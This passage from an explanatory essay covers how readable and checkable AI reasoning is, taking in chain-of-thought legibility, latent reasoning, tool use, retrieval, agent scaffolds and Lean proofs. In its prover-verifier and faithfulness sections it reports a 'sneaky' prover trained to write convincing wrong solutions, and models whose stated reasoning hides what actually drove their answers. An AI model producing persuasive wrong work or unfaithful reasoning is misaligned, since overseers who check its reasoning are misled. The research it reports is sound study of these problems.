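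Among the full-size models, R1 is more readable than R1-Zero. It scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9 per cent. In programming contests, R1 outperformed 96.3 per cent of human participants, while R1-Zero outperformed 80.4 per cent. R1 did worse on graduate-level science questions, scoring 71.5 per cent to R1-Zero's 75.8 per cent. R1 also went through extra stages of training, so these differences don't isolate the effect of readability on performance.

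Other experiments suggest that the effect on accuracy depends on which language a model has to use. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that forcing a Chinese model to reason only in Chinese lowered its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 5.6 percentage points but raised it on fill-in questions from China's university entrance exam. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 languages and found that models did notably better when forced to reason in the Latin alphabet or Chinese characters. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that reasoning in English with the key terms left in Korean beat reasoning in either language alone in most cases. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that when M-Thinker's developers removed its language-consistency reward,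 accuracy rose but the model answered every question in English.

These models tend to reason best in the languages that dominate their training data. Requiring them to use one of those languages may lower their scores slightly or not at all, while requiring another language can lower them by several points. Someone who knows two languages can still read text that mixes them, so these results don't measure how much scores would drop if models had to avoid text that nobody can follow.

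### Prover-verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. They first rewarded a model only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and later in training many of its solutions became unintelligible even though the answers were right.

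The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. The checkers judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but they were slower and made more mistakes on the trained model's solutions, especially on problems that the trained model often got wrong.

To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues set two models against each other over several rounds:

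1. They trained a small verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. They trained a larger prover under two prompts. As a "helpful" prover, it earned reward for right solutions that convinced the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earned reward for wrong solutions that did so.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and started again, so the verifier had to learn to catch subtler mistakes.

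By the end, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as the starting model's, and the prover was substantially more accurate than that model. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a gap Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The gap narrowed in later rounds, and its size depended on the verifier. The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

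The researchers did not fit a scaling law, so the experiment can't show whether the tax would grow with more computation. They suggest avoiding the tax by letting the model reason in any form and then write a separate proof for the checker. A person could then verify the answer without learning how the model found it. That would satisfy their definition of legibility, which concerns only how easily someone can check a solution.

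### How reinforcement learning changes the text

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 also suggest that training only for right answers makes reasoning harder to follow, though often not by much. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), this training lowered legibility by an average of 2.1 points, on a measure where the more readable models scored about 94. Human readers judged R1 more harshly in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), giving its reasoning the lowest ratings on all four measures of interpretability and giving the highest to correct steps generated by an algorithm.

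In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether other models could use a model's written reasoning. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, gave weak models longer and longer opening portions of each, and recorded how often those models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less useful chains of thought (correlation −0.39). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked second to last for usefulness.

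The pattern has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, came first and third for usefulness, and the correlation in the overall rankings of the 12 models is only about −0.17. Roytburg and colleagues also used only problems that all 12 models had solved, so the comparison leaves out the hardest ones, where readability may suffer most.

Some reasoning is nearly unintelligible. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a fragment of GPT-5's internal reasoning that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, found during its tests. The fragment includes the phrase "Ear illusions" among stray quotation marks and half-finished sentences.

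Such text may be less common than an early test suggested. That test found that much of R1's reasoning about graduate-level science was gibberish. *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, repeated the test with the model running on a different company's computers. On a scale where 7 or more meant highly illegible, the average score was 2.3 and no response scored above 5. R1 also answered more questions correctly, which suggests that the company running it in the first test had set it up badly. The researcher behind the first test found the re-run convincing, but noted that illegible text could still help a model even if readable text would help it more.

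*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes another attempt to produce text that was both illegible and useful. Researchers trained small versions of R1 on mathematics with the randomness of their word choice turned up. Several models began inserting nonsense such as stray code and fragments of other languages, while their accuracy held steady or rose. The steps needed for the answer still appeared in plain language between the fragments, and the models seemed to have learned to ignore the nonsense. Rewarding short answers didn't produce a useful private shorthand either. In one run that pushed a model towards shorter reasoning, accuracy fell from a peak of 80 per cent to 47 per cent.

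These training conditions were unrealistic, and larger models might make better use of illegible text. But if readability were holding models back, illegible text should improve their performance, and these experiments found no sign that it did. The simpler explanation for the illegible text is that a reward for the final answer doesn't discourage nonsense in the reasoning.

### Whether drift is unavoidable

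Sullivan and Koller go further and argue that limiting the drift of a model's language necessarily limits its performance. They define drift as

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $x$ is a question, $P_{\text{human}}$ gives the probability that people would write a particular chain of thought and answer, and $\pi$ gives the model's probability for the same text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and it is very large when the model almost never writes something that people often would.

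Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding only final answers puts no limit on how far a model's working can drift, because the reward doesn't depend on the working. Training on written solutions limits drift because the model has to reproduce the working too. Both results support the idea that drift happens because training leaves the working unconstrained.

They also prove that whatever limit designers put on drift, a model allowed to drift further could earn more reward. This is true of their measure, but it doesn't establish a price for readability. Suppose people write one of two clear English solutions to a problem, a right one 60 per cent of the time and a wrong one 40 per cent of the time. A model learns to write the right one and gives the wrong one with probability $q$. Its drift is

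$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{1-q} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{q},$$

which is about 1.2 when $q$ is 1 per cent and 3.0 when $q$ is 0.01 per cent, and grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. The model is drifting only because it makes fewer mistakes, and a person could have written every sentence.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that on problems people rarely solve, reasoning that still looked human would usually be wrong, so right answers would have to follow from reasoning whose meaning had changed. But the model could also learn to write the rare solutions that people get right, or new solutions in ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller also say that their theorems don't establish how much drift practical training requires. In their experiments, reinforcement learning caused more drift than training on written solutions when the task was new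 to the base model, and separate runs developed different language habits.

### Reasoning without words

For each token, a model that reasons in text turns everything so far into a vector $h$, uses $h$ to choose the token, and takes that token's vector as its next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that skips the choice of token and feeds $h$ straight back in as the next input. After several of these latent steps, the model returns to text and writes its answer.

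A token chosen from a list of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A vector of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits, although a model won't use all of them. Hao and colleagues found that a single vector could represent several possible next steps, so the model could explore them in parallel instead of committing to one. Their method, Coconut, beat written reasoning on some logic tasks that require a lot of search.

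Recurrent-depth and looped models do their extra work inside the network. They turn the question into an initial state $H^{(0)}$ and pass it through the same block of layers $f$ again and again:

$$H^{(t)} = f\big(H^{(t-1)}\big), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T.$$

The model produces its output from $H^{(T)}$. Increasing $T$ gives the model more computation without adding parameters or lengthening the text. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) reports large gains on reasoning tasks from this approach, but describes its models as a proof of concept.

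*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) reports that no earlier latent method matched written reasoning on mathematics in models above a billion parameters, and that the gap widened with size. The argument against legible design predicts the opposite. One likely reason for the gap is that written reasoning provides a training target at every step. The theory of step supervision also predicts this advantage. Some latent methods borrow it. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes one called CODI, which trains a model's hidden vectors to match those of a model that reasons in text.

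The same June 2026 paper on looped transformers introduced LOTUS, which matched written reasoning on grade-school mathematics at 3 billion parameters. Its thinking phase took between two-fifths and about a seventh of the time, depending on how wordy the written version was. These savings are in waiting time, which running steps in parallel can reduce without reducing computation. Apparently no one has compared latent and written reasoning at equal computation in models anywhere near the size of the leading ones.

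The two kinds of reasoning can also work together. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) found that one extra pass through the layers worked best, but alone it brought only single-digit gains. Combining it with written reasoning improved performance by more than the sum of the two separate gains. The paper suggests that text breaks a problem into steps while the extra pass improves the representation behind each step.

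No leading developer appears to have said that its best model reasons mainly in latent form. Open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B write their reasoning as text, while the designs of the leading closed models are trade secrets. When Quanta Magazine asked how an OpenAI model had solved a well-known mathematical problem in May 2026, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck pointed to its chain of thought. The company had released only a rewritten summary of that chain of thought. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, but this could happen with or without latent reasoning.

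### Readable and faithful

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Text can be clear without being faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. For some pairs, the models consistently answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. Something other than the stated argument must have influenced those answers.

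A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. *TRACE* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models used hints to reach their answers but mentioned the hints in the text less than half the time.

Some researchers question whether the words in a model's written reasoning matter at all. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open models in which 30 to 60 per cent of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answer. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and performance on a formal task didn't fall. Researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could sometimes replace a written chain of thought.

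None of these results shows that leading models could do without meaningful text. A step that repeats or checks an earlier one may have little effect on most answers but still matter when the earlier step is wrong. Dots let a model compute more in parallel, but they can't carry a result from one step to the next. If a problem needs more steps in sequence than a model has layers, the written tokens have to carry some of the intermediate results, though not necessarily in their ordinary meaning. Researchers who spoke to Quanta accepted that findings about smaller open models may not apply to the latest systems.

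The success of written reasoning is still limited evidence for legible design, because a model can reach its answer partly through computation that bypasses the text, so the text may be unfaithful. If the bank in the loan example used a reasoning model, a clear paragraph about an applicant's irregular income wouldn't show that the irregular income affected the decision. The bank would have to change that part of the text or the application and see whether the estimate changed.

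Training can make a model's reasoning more faithful, and this may also make it more readable. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, models trained only to be faithful wrote the most legible reasoning, scoring an average of 1.5 points higher for legibility than the starting models.

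## Tool use and retrieval in current systems

Leading language models now call calculators, code interpreters, search engines and databases. Each call moves part of the computation into a separate program, and a person can see exactly what went in and what came out, whereas a chain of thought may leave out what determined the answer. People designed these tools, mostly for other people to use, so tool use looks like a case of hand-designed parts remaining in the most general AI systems.

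A tool call is text. The developer gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. When the model writes a request in the agreed format, the program around it pauses the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then continues.

### Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers

Suppose someone asks a model for 314,159,265,358 × 271,828,182,845. The answer is 85,397,342,226,185,298,383,510. With the digits $a_i$ and $b_j$ of the two numbers counted from the right, starting at zero, long multiplication finds digit $c_k$ of the answer from

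$$t_k = r_{k-1} + \sum_{i} a_i\, b_{k-i} = 10\,r_k + c_k,$$

where $t_k$ is the total for column $k$, $c_k$ is the last digit of that total and $r_k$ is the carry. The last digit of the answer comes from 8 × 5 = 40, which gives 0 and carries 4. The next comes from 5 × 5 + 8 × 4 + 4 = 61, which gives 1 and carries 6. The whole calculation takes 144 products of single digits. The twelfth digit from the right needs 12 of them, plus a carry that depends on every earlier column.

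A model can produce the answer in three ways:

| Method | What a reader sees | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 23 digits | Only whether the answer is right |
| Write out the working | Products, column totals and carries | Each step, although the model may not have relied on it |
| Call Python | `314159265358 * 271828182845` and the output | That the model copied the numbers correctly and chose the right operation; anyone can run the line again |

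To see what happens in the first case, a researcher has to examine the network's internals. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) did this in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, using a two-layer transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers. Trained on questions and answers, the network got less than 1 per cent right. It learned the digits at either end of the answer but never the middle ones. A 12-layer network also got less than 1 per cent right. Another network, trained with worked steps that the researchers gradually removed, reached 100 per cent.

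The researchers then found the column totals inside the successful network by training a probe, a simple formula that estimates a chosen quantity from the network's internal numbers. The first layer stored products of digit pairs at earlier positions in the text, and the second layer collected the ones it needed. This is recognisably long multiplication, but finding it took a research project on a tiny model, and the explanation covers only that model.

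Without tools, larger networks do better. Bai and colleagues cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95 per cent on the same task after training on it. The layout of the digits also matters. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication is hard for transformers because of how people arrange the digits for them. On squared paper, each step of long multiplication involves only two neighbouring digits and a carry.

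The Python call avoids the problem because Python's multiplication routine is hand-designed, public and exact. The call doesn't show why the model chose Python, but a reader hardly needs to know that for this question.

### What tools add to accuracy

Developers sometimes publish scores for the same model with and without tools. Scientific American reported xAI's results for Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 academic questions from more than 100 fields. The other rows of the table give results OpenAI and Anthropic published for their own models.

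| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Tools allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Grok 4 (July 2025) | 25.4% | 38.6% | Code and web search |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40% | 53% | Code and web search |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | OpenAI o3 (April 2025) | 88.9% | 98.4% | Python |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | GPT-4o (March 2025) | 38% | 90% | Web search |

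Tools removed about a fifth of the wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam and more than four-fifths on AIME and SimpleQA. The difference makes sense because many questions in Humanity's Last Exam need expert reasoning that no tool supplies. An AIME answer is always a whole number from 0 to 999, so a short program can often try every case, and a SimpleQA answer is usually on a web page.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of tools. The GPT-4o that searched the web was a version OpenAI had trained further for searching. A model with tools usually also reads and writes more text before it answers, so part of the gain may come from extra computation. A model with web access may also find a test's answers online. xAI's highest score, 44.4 per cent, came from a version that runs several agents at once, which adds computation as well as tools.

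### The standard retrieval pipeline

Retrieval gives a model documents it did not learn from in training. Suppose the bank in the loan example wants a model to answer questions about its lending manual. The standard method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), has five steps:

1. Split. A program cuts the manual into passages of perhaps 300 words.
2. Embed. A trained network turns each passage into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
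3. Index. A database stores the vectors so that it can search them quickly.
4. Fetch. The network embeds the question too, and the database returns the $k$ passages whose vectors are closest to it.
5. Generate. The language model receives the question and those passages, and writes an answer.

A common measure of closeness between a question $q$ and a passage $d$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

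$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}.$$

People choose the passage length, the measure of closeness and the value of $k$. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) points out that in this basic form the language model plays no part in the search. If the manual states a rule in one passage and its exception in the next, and the database fetches only the first, the model cannot recover the exception.

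People can read only the input and output of the retrieval pipeline. A loan officer can read the passages the model received, but nobody can tell from two vectors why one passage ranked above another.

### Reading everything instead

As models became able to take in more text, developers could give them whole documents instead of searching for relevant passages. Early comparisons of the two approaches had mixed results. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) recounts that a Llama 2 model with room for about 4,000 tokens and simple retrieval matched a version that read up to 16,000 tokens of the full document. In a later test, GPT-4 was more accurate on several benchmarks when it read whole documents. In another, retrieval could again be more accurate if the program kept the retrieved passages in their original order.

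*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports that more recent work mostly finds reading everything to be more accurate but much more expensive. In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026), reading everything took about 248,000 input tokens and cost 11.8 cents per answer on average. Retrieval took about 8,500 tokens and cost less than half a cent, excluding the cost of the search itself.

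Long context replaces all the hand-designed parts of retrieval with more computation, much as Sutton's account would suggest. It also makes the answer harder to trace, because the source is somewhere in the manual but nothing in the process singles out a passage unless the model quotes one.

### Agents that search for themselves

In the third approach, the model itself chooses a query, reads the results, and decides whether to search again or open a file. Many of these agents use ordinary command-line tools such as grep, which lists every line containing a given word or pattern.

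*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0 per cent correctly using an embedding-based retriever and 80.0 per cent when it searched the raw files with command-line tools. The total cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The command-line version ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the retriever version ran in a different program, so the search method may not explain the whole gain.

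In a test on 100 of the questions with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, the agent using command-line tools answered 73 correctly, compared with 45 for the agent with the embedding retriever. It did so even though it came across only 28 per cent of the relevant documents on average, compared with 57 per cent for the other agent. Li and colleagues attribute this to what the agent did after it found a useful document, such as looking for an exact phrase, reading the lines around it and using a name it found there in the next search. An agent restricted to grep and reading files answered 61 correctly with about as many tool calls as the embedding version.

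The method works less well in large collections. When the researchers expanded the collection from 100,000 to 200,000 documents by adding unrelated ones, accuracy fell by 13.6 points and the number of tool calls more than doubled. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was only 37.5 per cent, so someone searching millions of documents still needs an index.

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions about long chat histories, using ten combinations of model and surrounding program. Grep was more accurate in all ten when the results were inserted directly into the text the model read. When the model had to open a file to see the results, embedding search was more accurate in five. With GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, putting the results in a file was alone enough to lower grep's accuracy from 93.1 to 55.2 per cent.

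These results should be read with some care. Claude Opus 4.6, using grep in Claude Code on the full histories, scored 76.7 per cent in the first experiment and 94.0 per cent in the second, although the settings appear to have been the same. In the researchers' own program, even the "grep-only" agents started with 15 passages from an embedding search. The questions also suit grep, because many answers are exact dates or amounts that appear word for word in the chats.

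Direct comparisons of all three approaches are rare. *LongR* (2026) reports that a model trained to reason over long texts beat both basic retrieval and two search agents on LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test about long documents. But the search agents had only 7 billion parameters, and one scored 28.4 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a leading model could do as a search agent.

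Developers of coding agents have largely settled on the third approach. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents in July 2026, including Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found no embedding-based retrieval of code. The agents rely on keyword search, reading files, and plain-text project notes that people write and the agent loads automatically. *ContextBench* (2026), which compared five coding agents, also suggests that the more elaborate retrieval systems may be over-engineered.

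### What was dropped and what stayed readable

These agents no longer use a fixed passage length, a vector index or a rule that the search returns $k$ passages. They still retrieve text from documents with identifiable sources. Grep can give the file and line number of each match, a more precise location than a 300-word passage.

The change also made the search easier to read. An engineer who wonders why a coding agent missed a file can look at the words it searched for, but a vector-based ranking offers no similar explanation. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) argues for agent search on these grounds, calling conventional retrieval a black box. According to the argument against legible design, systems should become less readable as people remove hand-designed structure. Here, removing that structure replaced an unreadable learned part with a readable tool, and accuracy often improved.

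Showing a source does not prove that the model used it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* distinguishes between evidence being available and the answer depending on it. A model might fetch the right page of a bank's manual and then answer from what it remembers of other banks. The bank could test this by changing the page and asking again.

Free search doesn't always beat a designed procedure. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) presents R3Con, a system for questions whose evidence is scattered over hundreds of documents. One example question is whom Dracula killed, given the letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings that make up the novel. A newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's wheel, and only the ship's log shows that it is the captain.

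R3Con works through three fixed stages:

1. The model summarises what each document contributes to the question, then does so again with the summaries of all the other documents in view.
2. It designs a structure for the information, such as a table of deaths with columns for the victim, the cause and the evidence, and fills it in from the documents.
3. A coding agent answers the question using the summaries and the table.

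When all systems used the same 35-billion-parameter model, R3Con beat the best of nine alternatives by 19.9 percentage points on one benchmark and 8.4 on another. The alternatives included coding agents without restrictions on how they searched. On the first benchmark, R3Con also beat Claude Code running the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5, at just over a quarter of the cost.

People designed the three stages, but the model chooses the structure and its contents, and a person can read the finished table. Thin structure like this has often lasted. However, the system's own developers reported the result, and they did not test whether a leading model would gain as much from the same procedure. If such a model could organise the documents well without being told to, the advantage might shrink.

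### Marcus's argument

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI entrepreneur, has argued for decades that AI needs neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols used in algebra and computer programs. He sees tool use as a vindication. His July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* says the approach is "quietly winning". In a 2026 essay, *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus extends the claim to Claude Code. He writes that a model calling code is "asking symbolic AI to do an important part of the work". He also argues that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. Part of his case concerns the hand-written program around the model rather than the tools the model calls.

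In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus also cites a Tufts University experiment on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of blocks must be moved one at a time without placing a larger block on a smaller one. A robot system that combined a neural network for perception with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the best purely neural system. It also solved a four-block version unseen in training 78 per cent of the time, which the neural systems never solved, and it used about a hundredth of the energy. Marcus acknowledges that the researchers built the hybrid for this purpose. A short program can solve the puzzle exactly for any number of blocks, so it is the sort of problem where built-in structure should help most.

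In *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (Scientific American, November 2025), Sutton says the bitter lesson still applies and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He doesn't discuss tools that a model learns to call. The article also quotes the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who considers the argument a distraction and uses whatever makes her robots better.

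### How models learn to use tools

Someone who accepts the bitter lesson can reply to Marcus that the model learns how to use the tool, even though the tool itself is fixed. Nobody writes a rule telling the model to call Python whenever a number has more than six digits. Ethan Mollick made a similar point in One Useful Thing in autumn 2026. He writes that companies put a huge effort into systems that fed models the right information at the right time, and then the models learned to look for it themselves.

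Developers' accounts of training support this reply. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 and o4-mini when to use tools as well as how. The method is much the same as for written reasoning, except that the model's attempts include tool calls, so training also reinforces successful choices about when to call a tool and what input to give it. Training doesn't change the tool or depend on how it works.

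*CodeGrep* (2026) applied this to search alone. An open 30-billion-parameter coding agent used an average of 631,000 tokens for each software fault it fixed, many of them to find the right file. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate 14-billion-parameter model to find files for it. Better search did not consistently lead to more fixes or shorter runs, and seemed to help only once the results were precise enough. Learning can therefore improve one skill without improving the whole system by much.

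Marcus is right that these systems contain symbolic parts and that these raise accuracy. By Glasmachers's definition, the systems aren't trained end to end, since no gradient passes through the Python interpreter. But Marcus's claim that the improvement comes from symbolic parts instead of scaling doesn't follow, because the same tools work better with a stronger model. When Sen and colleagues gave grep to two Anthropic models inside Claude Code, the smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 55.2 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 76.7. In their own program, Haiku scored 83.6 and Opus scored 93.1.

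The tools also differ in how much human knowledge they contain. A Python interpreter can run any program and contains no knowledge of lending or chemistry, so it is closer to the general methods Sutton recommends than to the chess knowledge in Deep Blue. A planner built for one puzzle is the kind of specialised part he warns against. Marcus counts both as symbolic AI, but evidence that models benefit from an interpreter is weak support for building more single-puzzle planners.

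Whether models will keep using tools that people can read matters more for legibility than who wins this argument. There are practical reasons to expect that they will. Tools made for people come with manuals and millions of examples in the training text, and a processor can do exact arithmetic with almost no computation. Writing out 144 products would take a model hundreds of tokens, whereas the Python call takes a few dozen. But a model can also write its own tools, and nobody may have time to read a thousand-line program written for a single question, even if it is readable in principle.

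## Pipelines and agent scaffolds

Part of Marcus's argument concerns the scaffold, or harness, which is the hand-written program around the model in a product such as Claude Code. The scaffold supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory, and controls the order of steps. The strictest kind is a pipeline, which runs the same steps in the same order every time. An agent scaffold lets the model choose each action after seeing the result of the last one.

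Scaffolds are a quick test of the bitter lesson. People build them from their own ideas about how to do a task, and every few months a new model comes out that may not need them.

### What a scaffold contains

Suppose a company wants an agent to build a booking website. An elaborate scaffold might have five parts:

- Planner. One call to the model turns a short request into a detailed specification.
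- Roles. Copies of the model get different instructions, so that one writes code and another tests it.
- Context management. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window fills up, the program can delete the oldest messages, replace them with a summary (compaction), or start a fresh copy of the model with a handover note (a context reset).
- Memory. The agent saves notes in files, which remain available after the window has been cleared.
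- Checks. The program runs tests, asks another copy of the model for a verdict, or waits for a person's approval.

Most of these parts produce text a manager could read, such as specifications, handover notes and test reports. The text shows what passed between the steps, but not how the model arrived at it.

### How long a scaffold stays ahead

Let $P(m,s)$ be the score of model $m$ in scaffold $s$. When people say that a new model has overtaken a scaffold, they usually mean

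$$P(\text{new}, \text{simple}) > P(\text{old}, \text{elaborate}).$$

This shows that waiting for the new model would have worked at least as well as building the scaffold. To show that the scaffold has become useless, someone would also have to put the new model in it and find no improvement. Suppose that a scaffold adds 10 points to any model's score and that models gain 2 points a month. A model without the scaffold would overtake the original system after five months, but the scaffold would still add 10 points to the new model's score.

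One scaffold's lead on ARC-AGI-2 was very short. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Johan Land, 2026) describes a scaffold that generates candidate answers separately through text, images and code. A judge model then compares the reasoning behind all the candidates in a single prompt. On 3 February 2026, Land's system had a score of 72.9 per cent. Nine days later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was reported at 84.6 per cent.

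Deep Think is a Gemini mode that uses extra computation to explore several lines of thought, so Google had moved part of what Land's scaffold did into its own product. Scaffolds still helped, however. On 27 February the AI company Imbue (2026) reported a score of 95 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro in a scaffold that repeatedly modifies candidate programs and keeps the better ones. The same scaffold multiplied the score of Kimi K2.5, an open model, by 2.8. These are Imbue's own figures, but they suggest that a scaffold can remain useful after newer models replace the one it was first built for.

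According to Symbolica (2026), another AI company, leading entries for these puzzles have an agent write a rule as a Python program, run it on the example grids and use any mismatches to revise it. That loop is fairly general, but Symbolica adds that most such scaffolds build assumptions specific to the puzzles into their strategy. Sutton expects that kind of hand-designed structure to lose.

In research mathematics, one scaffold's lead lasted about four months. Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of agents for mathematical research, scored 48 per cent in May 2026 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September. Between the two results, Epoch corrected errors in the problems and reduced the set to 43, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The errors may have caused some of the co-mathematician's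 correct answers to be marked wrong, but they are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

### Olympiad mathematics and Lean

Google DeepMind's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, seem to show a hand-designed language becoming unnecessary. In 2024 its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, for a silver-medal score of 28 out of 42. Experts first translated the problems into formal languages by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the contest's limit of 4.5 hours per session. It solved five problems, for a gold-medal score of 35.

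AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which people and machines can state theorems and prove them. This short Lean proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : ℤ)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn]; ring⟩
```

The first three lines state the claim that if $a$ and $b are each twice some whole number, then so is $a + b$. The next two lines name those whole numbers $m$ and $n$. The last line gives $m + n$ as the required number, substitutes for $a$ and $b$, and uses a routine called `ring` to do the remaining algebra.

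A small program called the kernel then checks every step against Lean's rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, it makes no difference whether a mathematician, a language model or random search produced it. A person still has to read the theorem's statement. If someone had mistakenly left out the 2 in all three places, the statement would still be true and Lean would accept a proof of it, but the theorem would not be about even numbers.

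DeepMind lost automatic proof checking when it switched from Lean to English. Lean's kernel could check the 2024 proofs, but human graders had to read the 2025 proofs and decide whether each step was sound. Graders can manage that for five school-level proofs, but not for thousands of long research proofs.

In 2024, AlphaProof used formal language both to work out its proofs and to check them. The 2025 result shows that models no longer need to work in formal language to solve Olympiad problems, but people still need a check they can trust, however good the model is. The two uses can be separated by having a model translate its finished answer into Lean, much as OpenAI's prover-verifier researchers suggested.

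Lean makes a proof checkable without necessarily making it understandable. A machine-written proof might run to thousands of lines and give a mathematician little idea of why the theorem is true. Such a proof is legible only in the narrower sense those researchers used.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The only difference was the harness:

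| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember, and neither contains advice about how to play the games. In the Standard harness, the model has to choose which notes to carry forward, and people can read all of them. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compact the history when it gets too long.

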